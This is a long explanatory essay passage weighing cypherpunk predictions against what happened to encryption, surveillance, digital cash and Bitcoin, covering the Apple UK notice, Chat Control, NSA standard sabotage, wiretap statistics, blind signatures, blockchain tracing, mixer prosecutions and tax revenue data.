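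The FBI's computer laboratory estimated that encryption appeared in 5–6% of its 2,000 cases in 1996. Denning and Baugh put the worldwide total at 500 to 1,000 cases and expected it to grow by 50–100% a year. Their follow-up, *Hiding Crimes in Cyberspace* (1999), found encryption in 12 of 299 FBI case reports from 1998, or 4%. They thought the earlier estimate might have been too high, or that more criminals now owned computers without knowing how to use encryption. The later sample might also have been unrepresentative.

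The study did not use a random sample, and its main finding was about seized computers. Its evidence on wiretaps was much more limited: the FBI had been unable to help decrypt 5 intercepts in 1995 and 12 in 1996. The study therefore gave good reason to doubt that seizing computers was becoming useless, but it left the forecast about wiretaps largely untested.

In a post to the list in August 1997, Stewart welcomed the news that Denning had become less certain ("Way to go, Dorothy!"). But in her testimony the following month, she still warned that police were "at the leading edge" of what could become a serious threat. By 2001 she had called her 1996 article "overly alarmist", written that the situation "in no way resembles anarchy", and said that she did not advocate controls on cryptography within the United States. She had collected evidence on her own forecast and changed her mind when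 the evidence contradicted it, which few of the people in this argument did.

### Encryption becomes the default

One forecast in the 1997 testimony has proved very accurate. Denning and Baugh wrote that the effect on police would depend on what companies built into popular software, especially preinstalled software, because many criminals would not bother with an add-on but would use whatever came with the computer.

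Encryption spread first through online shopping and banking. A protocol called Secure Sockets Layer (SSL), and later its successor, encrypted the connection between a browser and a website. Google reports that the share of pages loaded over encrypted connections in its Chrome browser rose from less than half in 2015 to about 95% by 2020. This encryption stops a stranger on the network from reading a customer's credit card number. It is not end-to-end encryption and does not protect customers from the company that runs the website, which still receives everything they type.

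Encryption of phones and messages spread later, after Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, exposed the agency's mass surveillance in 2013 and American technology companies wanted to win back their customers' trust. In September 2014 Apple announced that new iPhone software would encrypt the phone by default, and Google promised the same for Android within days. In April 2016 WhatsApp finished turning on end-to-end encryption for its more than one billion users. Facebook Messenger began making it the default for personal chats in December 2023. WhatsApp passed three billion monthly users in 2025, so on the most generous reading of the use claim, which counts everyone who uses strong encryption whether or not they know it, the cypherpunks were right by a wide margin.

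The export rules explain only part of the delay. WhatsApp finished adding end-to-end encryption sixteen years after the government lifted most of them. Companies could have offered it during those years but mostly chose not to, and PGP was still used mainly by specialists. Police and intelligence agencies also had other ways to get information, whether or not people used encryption.

How encryption spread also changed what governments could do about it. Nobody could recall PGP from every computer that held a copy, but WhatsApp's users depend on one company to keep encryption on, and a government can give that company orders.

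### Britain's order to Apple

The British government gave Apple such an order, a secret technical capability notice requiring a company to keep the ability to help investigators. Apple's Advanced Data Protection (ADP) is an optional feature that keeps the keys to most of a customer's online backup on the customer's own devices, so Apple cannot read that data even if a court asks. Apple responded in February 2025 by ending the offer of ADP to new British users, according to Six Colors' *Finally, Apple can reveal the UK backdoor demand* (2026). The Record reported Apple's statement that it had never built "a backdoor or master key" to its products and never would.

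For almost two years officials refused to say whether the notice existed. On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court for certain national security cases, confirmed that it did. The judges rejected the argument that confirming it would harm national security, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*. They did not decide whether the notice was lawful. The campaign group Liberty (2026) disclosed in August that Apple had brought a second complaint. A full hearing is due in the first half of 2027. A government spokesperson said the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its ability to help the police.

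Apple, one of the world's largest companies, has withdrawn an end-to-end encryption feature, but only in the UK. Users elsewhere could still turn it on in late November, according to Apple's support page as reported in *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), a news digest. British users can still download other encryption software. The survival claim therefore still holds for the technology, but British users who relied on Apple for it have lost that protection.

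### Europe and the United States

The European Union has been arguing since 2022 over a child sexual abuse regulation that opponents call "Chat Control". The European Commission's first proposal would have covered encrypted messages. A service that cannot read its users' messages can scan them only on the phone, before encryption or after decryption. In November 2025 national governments dropped the explicit duty to scan all private messages, according to a report that Tsai (2025) quotes in *EU Council Approves New "Chat Control" Mandate*.

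Negotiators have now provisionally excluded end-to-end encrypted content from the regulation, as *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control negotiations* (2026) explains. The exclusion could still change before the text is final. The digest's Chinese edition, *歐盟 Chat Control 協商裡的加密與自願掃描範圍* (2026), summarizes a leaked German cable reporting that France's representative described the exclusion as a concession by governments to the European Parliament. A temporary law, valid until 3 April 2028, lets companies voluntarily scan unencrypted messages and does not apply to encrypted ones.

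The remaining dispute is mostly about messages that companies can already read. Parliament wants searches limited to particular users and approved by a judge, while the Commission and the governments want broader powers, as Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*. *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026) publicized a letter in which nearly 600 scientists opposed indiscriminate scanning. Negotiators hope to finish on 8 December 2026, but they were still divided on important points on 2 December, according to Reuter (2026) in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*.

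In the United States, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, passed in 1994 in the middle of the Clipper fight, requires telephone companies to ensure that their networks can be wiretapped. Privacy groups won an important exception: a carrier does not have to decrypt a customer's communication unless it supplied the encryption and has the information needed to undo it. Carriers can therefore offer encryption without holding a key. In 2014 James Comey, then the FBI's director, called on Congress to make companies keep a way in for investigators with a warrant.

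American officials, however, objected when the order came from Britain. In February 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, expressed "grave concern" about the demand and ordered a legal review. President Trump compared it to something one hears about in China.

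## Did encryption reduce surveillance?

Encryption has made it much harder to read messages in transit. But companies collect far more information about people than they did in the 1990s, and governments can often get that information without breaking encryption. On privacy, the cypherpunks' claim about power has held up less well than their claims about the tool, its survival and its use.

### Ways around encryption

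4liberty.eu's *Encryption Paradox* uses "encryption workarounds", a term from the law professor Orin Kerr and the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, for lawful efforts to get a readable copy of someone's data. The simplest is to ask a company that has a readable copy. *AI, Encryption, and the Sins of the 90s* (Whittaker, 2024) gives the example of Jessica Burgess, a Nebraska mother who helped her daughter get an abortion in 2022. Meta gave the police the pair's Facebook Messenger conversations, which became key evidence against both women, and Burgess went to prison for two years. Messenger did not yet encrypt personal chats end to end by default. It does now, so the same request would be much less likely to produce the text of the messages.

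A company that can't read a message still has to know where to deliver it, so it has the metadata that worried Chaum. A chat may end up in a cloud backup that the storage company can read. Investigators can take over a phone and read messages before they are encrypted or after they are decrypted. They can also buy records, such as the locations that phone apps collect and data brokers sell. An intelligence agency can weaken an encryption standard before anyone uses it, so that products built on it only look secure.

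Suppose Ana is in the waiting room of a cancer clinic and sends Ben a WhatsApp message: "Running late, start without me." Nobody between the two phones can read it, but several parties can still learn something:

| Party | What it can learn |
|---|---|
| Ana's mobile carrier | Roughly where her phone is, and when it exchanges data with WhatsApp |
| WhatsApp | Both phone numbers, the time, and the internet addresses the phones connect from |
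| Apple or Google, which delivers the alert to Ben's phone | That WhatsApp sent him a notification, and when |
| The company that stores Ben's backup | The text, if he backs up his chats without end-to-end encryption |
| A data broker | That Ana's phone was at the clinic, if another app on it sells her location |
| Someone who has hacked either phone | Almost everything on it, including the text |
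| Ben | The text, which he can show to anyone |

The text is harmless, but the location could suggest that Ana is seriously ill, and encrypting the message doesn't hide the location. If she switched to Signal, which keeps almost no records of who talks to whom, the messaging company would learn much less, but the carrier and the data broker would still learn just as much.

### The Snowden documents

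Much of what the public knows about the secret workarounds comes from files Edward Snowden leaked in 2013. In *The NSA's Secret Campaign to Crack, Undermine Internet Encryption*, published that September, Ball, Borger and colleagues used the files to report that the NSA had begun a secret campaign against encryption in 2000, after losing the public argument over the Clipper chip. The agency spent billions of dollars, including more than $250 million a year on one project to influence the design of commercial products. It persuaded or forced companies to cooperate, kept a database of keys for particular products, and broke into computers to copy messages before encryption. By 2010 its British partner, GCHQ, was unscrambling the traffic of 30 targets who used virtual private networks (encrypted connections across the internet) and aimed to add 300 more.

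The NSA also appears to have sabotaged a cryptographic standard. Encryption software makes its keys from random numbers, and anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. In 2006 NIST adopted a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, which relied on two published constants. Whoever chose the constants could have kept a secret number that connected them. With that number and a little of the generator's output, they could predict everything it produced next. Two Microsoft cryptographers pointed out the weakness in 2007, and NSA memos in Snowden's files appear to confirm that the agency had put it there deliberately.

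The company RSA had helped defeat the Clipper chip. Yet *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer* (Menn, 2013) reported that RSA took $10 million from the NSA to make this generator the default in a widely used toolkit. Menn's sources for the payment were two people familiar with the contract, not Snowden's files. RSA categorically denied agreeing to include a known flaw, and several current and former employees told Menn that the government had misled the company. Princeton's technology policy center, CITP, thought it "fairly certain" that the backdoor existed, whatever RSA had known. It added that RSA stopped shipping the generator as the default only after NIST recalled the standard in September 2013.

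The campaign group EFF, which had defended Daniel Bernstein's right to publish his code, wrote after the RSA story that activists had thought they won the crypto wars in the 1990s, but "We were wrong." That was probably too gloomy, because the leaked files also record encryption that the NSA could not get past, and Snowden called properly implemented strong cryptography "one of the few things that you can rely on". The agency would hardly have spent billions on getting around encryption if it could already read everything. American intelligence officials defended the effort, saying they would not be doing their job if they didn't try to counter their adversaries' use of codes.

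### Whittaker's argument

Whittaker, who runs Signal, thinks the activists of the 1990s won the fight over encryption, but that the result was to "trade privacy for encryption". In her view, they distrusted only the state and trusted the market, while companies that made their money from advertising were building a larger surveillance system than any government had.

She starts with the Clinton administration, which wanted American companies to dominate a commercial internet. Customers would not send credit card numbers over a network that strangers could read, so businesses needed strong encryption. This gave powerful companies a reason to side with the activists. In 1997 the administration published a Framework for Global Electronic Commerce, which endorsed advertising as a way to fund the internet and put no limits on what private companies could record about people. Two years later, the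 administration gave up most of its export controls on encryption.

Companies were then free to decide where to use encryption and for whose benefit. They quickly adopted SSL to protect payments. The large email providers did not build in PGP, which would have kept messages private from the providers themselves. Whittaker argues that the police and intelligence agencies found this arrangement acceptable because they could quietly ask the companies for data that the government could never have collected itself. She admits she has "no hard proof" that officials gave up their fight over encryption for this reason.

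She extends the argument to AI, saying that the companies with the most personal data and the most computers were best placed to profit from it, and that training models gives them a reason to collect even more data. But she doesn't blame people for using Gmail or owning a MacBook, because individuals acting alone have little power over how companies design these systems. She wants the public to have a say in how the systems work and whom they serve.

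Her main source on advertising is *Profit over Privacy* (Crain, 2021), a history of the industry. It describes how Google first made its money by matching advertisements to the words in a search, which required no profile of the person searching. Someone looking up Yellowstone might see advertisements for nearby campsites. Its rival DoubleClick tracked people from site to site. After Google sold shares to the public in 2004, investors expected it to keep growing, but search advertising's share of all internet advertising had stopped rising, and Facebook and other social networks were using personal data to target advertisements. Google agreed to buy DoubleClick for $3.1 billion in 2007, and in 2009 it began, by default, to target people based on the websites they had visited. In 2012 it started combining each person's data from its different services.

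This history supports Whittaker's view that the outcome was not inevitable, since Google was already very profitable without the profiles. It also suggests that encryption was not the main cause. Crain blames competition, shareholders' demand for growth and the lack of a law against the profiling. Google changed course about ten years after the export controls ended. Privacy advocates objected to the DoubleClick deal, but the Federal Trade Commission approved it, saying it had little authority to consider privacy when reviewing a merger.

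Whittaker's account of the politics relies on the sociologist Karina Rider. In *The Privacy Paradox* (2016), Rider studied 112 congressional hearings and statements from 1993 to 1999. The dominant argument for loosening controls was that encryption would protect market transactions from criminals, and many speakers trusted markets more than government. In a later article based on the same material, Rider writes that lawmakers withdrew their proposals and spent the next decade working quietly with private firms to keep surveillance possible. Speeches in Congress are good evidence of how people argued for encryption but much weaker evidence that officials knowingly accepted a trade, which Whittaker says she cannot prove.

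Some cryptographers are designing "lawful-surveillance protocols", which are meant to give governments access to encrypted data without making other people's data less secure. *Security Is Not Enough* (Monteiro, 2026) argues that people who think of privacy only as security against criminals would have little argument against such a system, even though the government could still read their messages.

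Whittaker is less careful with the Snowden documents. She describes Bullrun, the NSA's program against encryption, as mainly a way to get surveillance data from companies, but Ball and colleagues describe it as an effort to defeat encryption that used help from companies as one of several methods. The documents do show that the NSA depended heavily on companies, and her argument depends on little more than that.

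Her charge that the activists distrusted only the state fits Tim May better than it fits Chaum or Hughes, who both worried about companies too. It is more accurate about the coalition that fought the export controls. The coalition needed companies' support, so it may have been reluctant to criticize what they did with their customers' data.

### What would have happened without it?

Whittaker calls the end of the export controls "an important win". She imagines a history in which the controls stayed and everyone had to use a badly designed government standard with a backdoor. She says online commerce and the corporate databases behind it could not then have grown as they did. If she is right, weaker encryption might have meant less commercial surveillance.

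Strong encryption probably reduced surveillance, compared with a system in which the government held the keys. Companies would probably have collected much the same data under that system. DoubleClick was already tracking people in the 1990s, when most web pages traveled unencrypted. It used databases and cookies, small files that let an advertiser recognize the same browser on different sites, and neither needs strong encryption. Shops would probably have moved online anyway, because a system with government keys could also have kept ordinary thieves away from credit card numbers. But the government would have found it easier to read people's messages.

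The spread of encryption after 2013, which Whittaker credits to Snowden's leaks, is further evidence. Encryption hinders bulk surveillance most. According to Ball and colleagues, the NSA and GCHQ wanted to decode everything passing through the internet's cables in real time and search it afterwards. When encryption prevents this, they have to target a particular phone, account or company, which takes more work per person. An agency can still do this to people it particularly wants to watch, but not to everyone.

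Whittaker replies that companies made most of these improvements and kept the power to reverse them. Apple's withdrawal of its encrypted backups in Britain, a year after her speech, illustrates that weakness.

### Are the police losing access?

American courts publish a yearly count of wiretaps, which excludes foreign intelligence work. It is the clearest measure of how often encryption hinders the police. The report covered by Boing Boing (2013) was the first to record encryption defeating court-approved taps. In the table below, the 2015 figures come from Engadget's *US wiretap operations encountering encryption fell in 2015* (2016). The rest come from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*, *Wiretap Report 2024* and summary for 2023. The figures combine federal and state taps.

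| Year | Wiretaps authorized | Met encryption | Share of all taps | Officials could not decrypt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 4,148 | 13 | 0.3% | 11 |
| 2023 | 2,101 | 472 | 22% | 425 |
| 2024 | 2,297 | 608 | 26% | 533 |
| 2025 | 1,735 | 525 | 30% | 486 |

In 2015 the police had little evidence that encryption was a serious obstacle. The Intercept's *Official Tally of Wiretaps Belies Government Scare Stories About Encryption* (2016) contrasted the 13 cases with the Obama administration's warnings. Amy Hess, a senior FBI official, had already admitted that the bureau had done "a really bad job collecting empirical data" (The Intercept, *FBI Keeps Telling Purely Theoretical Encryption Horror Stories*, 2015).

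The evidence is much stronger now. WhatsApp finished adding end-to-end encryption in 2016. In 2025, ten years after the count of 13, encryption appeared in almost a third of wiretaps, and officials could not get past it in 93% of those cases. The true share may be higher, because prosecutors had filed no report on 329 of the taps authorized that year. The figures also leave out cases in which detectives never asked for a tap because they knew the suspects used an encrypted app. But a tap that encounters encryption may still pick up ordinary phone calls.

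The number of wiretaps fell by 58% between 2015 and 2025. Some of the decline may come from detectives giving up on taps because of encryption, but the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts gives other reasons for the latest drop. The Drug Enforcement Administration had cleared a backlog of old cases the year before, and its taps fell from 1,157 to 416. Homeland Security investigators blamed government shutdowns, staff losses and new priorities. Wiretaps still led to 5,633 arrests in 2025, 3% more than in 2024.

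Dorothy Denning's 1994 fear about wiretaps now looks more accurate than her later retraction. The police have a reasonable complaint, because a list of two people's calls and movements often can't show what they were planning the way a recorded conversation can.

### The data governments request and buy

Paul Kocher, who helped design SSL, took the opposite view in 2013. He told Ball and colleagues that intelligence agencies had always worried about "going dark", but said, "This is the golden age of spying." Much of the evidence since supports him.

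Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad and requires companies to help. The agencies had an estimated 129,080 targets in 2017, according to HSToday's *ODNI Releases Annual Transparency Report on Use of National Security Authorities*. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) lists 291,824 for 2024 and 349,823 for 2025, nearly triple the 2017 figure. The program reaches more people than these totals count, because it also collects messages from anyone who writes to a target, including Americans. The totals also don't show how many of the messages were readable. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) reported that the law was about to lapse in June 2026 because Congress had not renewed it.

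Governments also buy data that anyone with enough money could buy. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police need a warrant to get a suspect's past movements from a phone company. It has never ruled on location data that police buy from a broker. In March 2026, the FBI told the Senate that it still bought such data, according to Techdirt's *FBI Tells Senate It’s Still Bypassing 4th Amendment By Purchasing Location Data* (2026).

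One of the products for sale is Webloc, which gathers phone locations from apps and advertising networks. Agents can use it to find which phones were in a given area at a given time. ABC News' *ATF cancels phone tracking contract after lawmakers raise concerns* (2026) reports that the federal firearms agency, ATF, ran more than 300 searches on it without a warrant, over 200 of them for active cases. Other customers include the American military, immigration enforcement, some local police forces, El Salvador's national police and Hungarian intelligence agencies.

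Nobody outside the federal law enforcement agencies knows how much commercial data they buy. In September 2026 ODNI published its first report on the intelligence agencies' purchases of such data, including how much sensitive data they buy and some of what they spend. In *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, Sherman (2026) wants Congress to require the same openness from federal law enforcement.

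The police and Kocher can both be right, because they are talking about different kinds of information. A detective in 1995 could listen to almost any suspect's phone calls but could not buy a list of the phones that had been outside a warehouse on a particular night. For most investigations the new records are probably more useful than the lost conversations, though not for a conspiracy in which the crucial evidence is what people said to each other. Encryption has given individuals real control over who can read their messages but very little over the records of where they go, what they buy and whom they contact, which is where companies and governments have gained most.

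Most of the recent limits on those records have come from politicians, judges and regulators. ATF dropped Webloc in June 2026 after two members of Congress, a prosecutor and a judge raised concerns about it. In one arson case, the agency had to go back and get a court order for phone company records instead. That same month, the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the Federal Communications Commission in its attempt to fine AT&T and Verizon for selling access to customers' locations, according to Techdirt's *location data* page.

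## What became of digital cash and untraceable markets?

Even when a card payment is encrypted, the bank keeps a record of it. The cypherpunks expected digital cash to solve this problem, and most of Tim May's larger forecasts (lost taxes, black markets, extortion) depended on money that nobody could trace. David Chaum's digital cash hid the payer almost perfectly, but hardly anyone used it. Bitcoin, which has a very different design, has attracted many millions of users, but all its payments are public.

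### A coin the bank signs without seeing

A digital banknote can be a number with a bank's digital signature on it. Any shop can check the signature, so nobody can forge the note. But if the bank sees the number when a customer withdraws the note, it can tell where she spent the note when the shop deposits it. *Blind Signatures for Untraceable Payments* (Chaum, 1983) proposed a way for the bank to sign the number without seeing it. The method is like signing the outside of an envelope lined with carbon paper, so that the signature goes through to the slip inside.

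The small RSA numbers from the first section are enough to show the method. The bank publishes 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret. Every result is the remainder after dividing by 33.

1. The customer picks a coin number, 5, and a secret factor, 2. She cubes the factor to get 8, multiplies it by 5 to get 40, and sends the bank the remainder, 7.
2. The bank takes a dollar from her account and signs what she sent by computing 7⁷, which leaves 28.
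3. She divides 28 by her factor and gets 14, the bank's signature on coin 5.
4. A shop checks the coin with the public key. 14³ is 2,744, which leaves 5, so the signature is good.

The customer can remove her factor because the bank's secret exponent undoes the cubing, turning the 2³ she put in back into 2.

During the withdrawal the bank saw only 7 and 28. It first sees 5 and 14 when the shop deposits the coin, and it has nothing to link them to the earlier pair. Another customer with coin 4 and factor 10 would also have sent 7, because 4 × 10³ is 4,000, which leaves 7 when divided by 33. The bank's records are equally consistent with either customer. In Scientific American, Chaum called such notes "unconditionally untraceable", even if the shop and the bank pool everything they know.

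A forger could cheat the toy version by starting with 14, cubing it and claiming to own coin 5. Real systems therefore accept only coin numbers with a special form, which a forger working backwards has almost no chance of producing.

Copying is a harder problem, because a coin is only a number. The bank can keep a list of spent coins and check each one during the sale, but Chaum thought this far too expensive for buying a newspaper. *Untraceable Electronic Cash*, by Chaum, Fiat and Naor, describes a way to catch cheats afterwards. Roughly, each coin contains many copies of the customer's account number, each split into two random-looking halves. The shop asks for one half of each pair, chosen at random, and learns nothing from them. If the customer spends the coin again, the second shop will almost certainly ask for a different selection, and the bank can then combine two matching halves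 to recover the account number. With 40 pairs, the chance that both shops make the same selection is about one in a trillion.

This design hid the identity of the buyer but not the seller, who had to deposit the coins in an account. According to Elon University's database, when a reporter suggested in 1994 that e-cash would help people evade taxes, Chaum called it "simply malicious slander" and pointed out that the bank would have records of the deposits. May wanted cash that hid both the buyer and the seller.

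### Why DigiCash failed

Chaum founded DigiCash in Amsterdam in 1990. By 1992 office workers in two buildings there could use its cards to pay for photocopies and coffee, and he thought similar systems could be widely used by the middle of the decade. He was sure that people urgently had to choose between anonymous and traceable money. "The choice can only be made once," he told Steven Levy in 1994 (preserved by Elon University).

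The only American bank to offer DigiCash's eCash ended its three-year experiment in September 1998, and DigiCash filed for bankruptcy protection that autumn. American Banker's *Bankrupt Digicash to Seek Financing, New Allies* reports that the bank's experiment had 5,000 customers, who together held "significantly less" than $100,000, an average of under $20 each. Deutsche Bank and several others had taken licenses but never got beyond pilots. The American banker in charge said there was no demand for anything else because the public felt safe using credit cards online.

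Former employees blamed Chaum. Next! Magazine's *How DigiCash Blew Everything* (1999), which reached the cypherpunks' list in translation, describes him as a brilliant, suspicious man who could not delegate and wrecked one deal after another. He refused to sign with the Dutch bank ING on the day its executives came to close the deal. Visa offered $40 million, and he asked for $75 million. Microsoft was rumored to have offered about $100 million to put ecash into Windows 95, but Chaum wanted a dollar or two for every copy. In March 1996 eleven employees told him they would leave unless he did. The article's author is unknown and several of the witnesses are anonymous, but the company's former head of finance told many of these stories under his own name.

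DigiCash probably missed its best chance because of bad management. A copy on every Windows computer might have given shops a reason to accept ecash, which might have given customers a reason to want it. But rivals with different managers failed at the same time. ESJ's *Boom then Bust* (1999) reports that First Virtual had sold off its electronic cash customers and that CyberCash's shares had fallen from $63.50 to about $13. Credit card companies already covered customers' losses from fraud, so anonymity was digital cash's main remaining selling point, and few people wanted to pay for it.

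DigiCash failed without any government suppressing it. May had correctly predicted that the tools for digital cash that hid the payer would exist, but his prediction that people would use it was almost completely wrong.

### Bitcoin removes the issuer

DigiCash also showed that digital cash is fragile when it depends on a company and a bank, because either can stop supporting it. Bitcoin depends on neither. Someone using the name Satoshi Nakamoto described it in 2008 and launched it in January 2009.

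A Bitcoin address is a public key, and its owner pays someone by signing a transfer to another address. Every full participant in the network keeps the complete history of transfers, so anyone can see whether the payer has already spent the coins. The participants must still agree on which of two conflicting payments came first, which had been the bank's job.

Bitcoin settles this with a guessing contest. Participants called miners collect recent payments into a block, add a number, and run everything through a scrambling function. They keep changing the number until the output starts with enough zeros. Nobody knows a better method than trial and error. The winner adds the block to the chain and receives new bitcoins, originally 50 and just over 3 since 2024. Each block refers to the one before it, so anyone trying to erase an old payment would have to redo that block and every later one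 faster than all the honest miners combined.

Bitcoin was an advance that strengthened the claim that digital cash could survive government attempts to stop it. May had argued that governments would have to close every issuer of digital cash in the world, but Bitcoin has no issuer. When China banned mining and trading in 2021, the network lost about half its computing power but regained it within months, as miners moved abroad or went underground.

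Bitcoin's public history makes it less private than Chaum's system, in which the bank could not tell who had spent a coin. Anyone with an internet connection can follow a bitcoin from address to address back to the day it was created, and the only protection is that addresses don't carry names.

### Following the coins

Meiklejohn, Pomarole and colleagues measured how weak that protection is in *A Fistful of Bitcoins* (2013). They bought coffee, silver quarters and a used CD, kept money at exchanges, placed bets, and opened an account at the drug market Silk Road without buying anything there. In each of their 344 transactions they could see which address the other party used, which let them put names on 1,070 addresses.

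They then used two rules to extend those names to other addresses. Suppose a customer has 3 bitcoins at one address and 4 at another, and she buys something for 6. Her software combines the two addresses in one payment, sends 6 to the seller and returns 1 to her at a new address. The first rule was that addresses combined in one payment belong to the same person, because signing the payment requires the keys to all of them. The second was that a new address receiving the leftover money belongs to the payer.

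The assumption about change is the riskier of the two. An early version of the rule seemed to be wrong in 13% of cases, mostly because a popular gambling site paid winnings back to the address a bet had come from. The researchers cut this estimate to 0.17% by allowing for these payments and waiting a week before labeling an address. A few bad links still merged the exchange Mt. Gox, Silk Road and other services into a single cluster of 1.6 million addresses, so they tightened the rule again. They eventually named over 1.8 million addresses, about 15% of the 12 million in existence.

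These were mostly the names of services, and they were useful because some of those services were exchanges. The researchers argued that exchanges had become "chokepoints" because anyone who wanted to turn a large sum into dollars had to go through one. Police with a subpoena could then ask the exchange who owned the account that received the coins. The researchers followed one wallet, apparently Silk Road's, that had once held 5% of all bitcoins. Of the 300 payments they examined as the money left, 54 went to exchanges. They also traced coins from seven thefts and found that some from six of them reached exchanges. In the seventh, the thief had left most of the money untouched.

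The method worked poorly against the thieves who mixed and split their coins most carefully, and the researchers warned that criminals could learn to defeat the rule about change. But in 2013 even most people with strong reasons to take precautions weren't taking them. One service that promised to hide the trail stole the researchers' money, and another twice sent them back their own coins, which suggested that it had no other customers.

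Investigators soon turned this kind of work into a business, and it later produced a body of case law. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld Roman Sterlingov's conviction for running the mixing service Bitcoin Fog and accepted the forensic evidence linking him to it, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*.

### The privacy tools and their developers

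Programmers responded by making payments harder to trace. CoinJoin was designed to counter the rule about addresses that pay together. Several strangers combine their coins in one payment and each gets back an equal amount, so an observer can't tell which coins belong to whom. Samourai Wallet, a phone app, ran a server that organized such payments. Tornado Cash did something similar on Ethereum, another public network. Users paid standard amounts into a shared pool. Each could later withdraw to a new address by proving mathematically that one of the deposits was theirs, without revealing which. In 2020 Tornado Cash's developers gave up the ability to change or stop the pools.

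Monero, a separate currency, hides the sender, the recipient and the amount by default. It is the closest thing in wide circulation to the cash May had in mind. No government has managed to shut it down, but governments have made it harder to buy. Binance, the largest exchange, dropped Monero in 2024, and European Union law will ban exchanges from handling such coins starting in July 2027.

The US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list in August 2022, saying that criminals, including North Korean hackers, had laundered billions of dollars through it. In November 2024 an appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its authority, because a program that nobody can alter or control isn't anyone's property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

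The people who wrote the software did much worse in court:

| Developer | Tool | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Alexey Pertsev | Tornado Cash | A Dutch court convicted him of money laundering in May 2024 and gave him five years and four months; he appealed |
| Roman Storm | Tornado Cash | A New York jury convicted him in August 2025 of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions evasion |
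| Keonne Rodriguez | Samourai Wallet | He pleaded guilty, and a judge gave him five years in November 2025 |
| William Hill | Samourai Wallet | He pleaded guilty, and a judge gave him four years in November 2025 |

Prosecutors accused these men of more than writing code. They said that Samourai's founders had invited criminals to use the service and had taken fees from it. Defenders reply that the developers of Tornado Cash never held anyone's money and could not have stopped a payment, so it makes little sense to require them to be licensed as money transmitters. That is a good argument about the pools, but Storm and his colleagues also ran a website that most people used to reach the pools.

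The prosecutions continued under Trump. Grey notes in *How the Left Lost the Plot on Crypto* that his administration gave the industry tax breaks and lighter regulation but still pursued the makers of privacy tools. Eric Hughes was right in 1993 that nobody can destroy widely copied software, and Tornado Cash's pools still work. But its developers lived in countries where police could arrest them, and programmers who build similar tools have to take that risk into account.

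### Where control gathered again

Bitcoin needs no bank, but most of its users rely on companies. Mining on one's own became impractical early on, so miners joined pools that share the rewards. Most newcomers bought coins through an exchange and left them there. Others now own shares in a fund and never hold a private key. For payments, the most common form of digital money by far is the stablecoin, a token whose issuer promises to keep it at a fixed value, usually one dollar.

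The figures below are approximate and describe the end of 2025.

| Part of the system | Who was largest | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Mining pools | Foundry USA and AntPool found about half of all new Bitcoin blocks | Leave a payment out of the blocks they assemble |
| Exchanges | Binance handled nearly 40% of trading on the big exchanges | Identify customers, freeze accounts and report to tax offices |
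| Funds and companies | BlackRock's fund held more than 750,000 bitcoins and the company Strategy more than 670,000, together about 7% of the total | Decide when to sell, and choose who stores the coins |
| Stablecoins | Tether and Circle had issued more than 80% of all stablecoins by value | Freeze the tokens at any address |

Grey, a legal scholar who wants the government to issue anonymous digital coins, concludes from this kind of concentration that cryptocurrency now serves to "entrench elite privilege". Finn Brunton told DW that many of the founders were deeply distressed that the institutions they had meant to replace had absorbed their inventions.

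These companies don't all have the same power, however. If the two biggest pools refused to process someone's payment, another would probably include it within the hour, and miners can quickly leave a pool. BlackRock's holdings give it no control over other people's bitcoins. An exchange can freeze only the coins that customers have left with it. Stablecoin issuers can freeze even the coins in a user's own wallet, and a US law of July 2025 requires the issuers it covers to be able to do so when they receive a lawful order. Circle had already frozen the stablecoins in Tornado Cash's sanctioned addresses in 2022.

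Stablecoins also depend on government money, whereas Jon Matonis forecast in the 1990s that digital cash would threaten governments' monopoly on money. Nearly all stablecoins are promises of dollars, and their issuers keep much of their reserves in American government debt. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it held over $3 billion of Circle's reserves, and the federal government's rescue of the bank's depositors kept Circle's stablecoin from failing.

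### Did governments run out of tax revenue?

May forecast "starvation of government tax revenues". Similarly, John Perry Barlow, a founder of EFF, wrote in 1993 that with digital cash the "payment of taxes might become more or less voluntary", according to Elon University's records. May allowed "decades" for the effect, and by 2024, 27 years had passed since he said so.

The OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025) gives average revenue in its member countries as a percentage of GDP, the size of the economy:

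| Year | All taxes | Personal income tax | Value added tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 30.8% | 9.3% | 5.1% |
| 2000 | 32.9% | 8.5% | 6.3% |
| 2010 | 31.5% | 7.2% | 6.3% |
| 2023 | 33.7% | 8.2% | 6.8% |
| 2024 (provisional) | 34.1% | | |

The 2024 figure is the highest on record. The 1990 average covers fewer countries because data for many Eastern European members begin later, so 2000 is a safer starting point. Revenue has risen since 2000 too.

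The average hides declines in some countries. In the United States, tax revenue fell from 28.3% of GDP in 2000 to 25.6% in 2024, but 2000 was the top of a stock market boom, and Congress has passed several large tax cuts since. Ireland's figure dropped from 30.8% to 21.7%, largely because its GDP jumped in 2015. Personal income tax, which May's offshore consultants would have dodged, did shrink after 1990. Most of that fall came before 2010, when Bitcoin was a year old and almost worthless, and the tax has recovered since.

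Rising revenue isn't quite conclusive, because it might have risen faster without cryptocurrency. But if evasion through cryptocurrency had already cost governments a tenth of their revenue, the OECD average would otherwise have been almost 38% of GDP, far above any average the OECD has recorded. A smaller loss is quite possible, but it would not starve governments of revenue.

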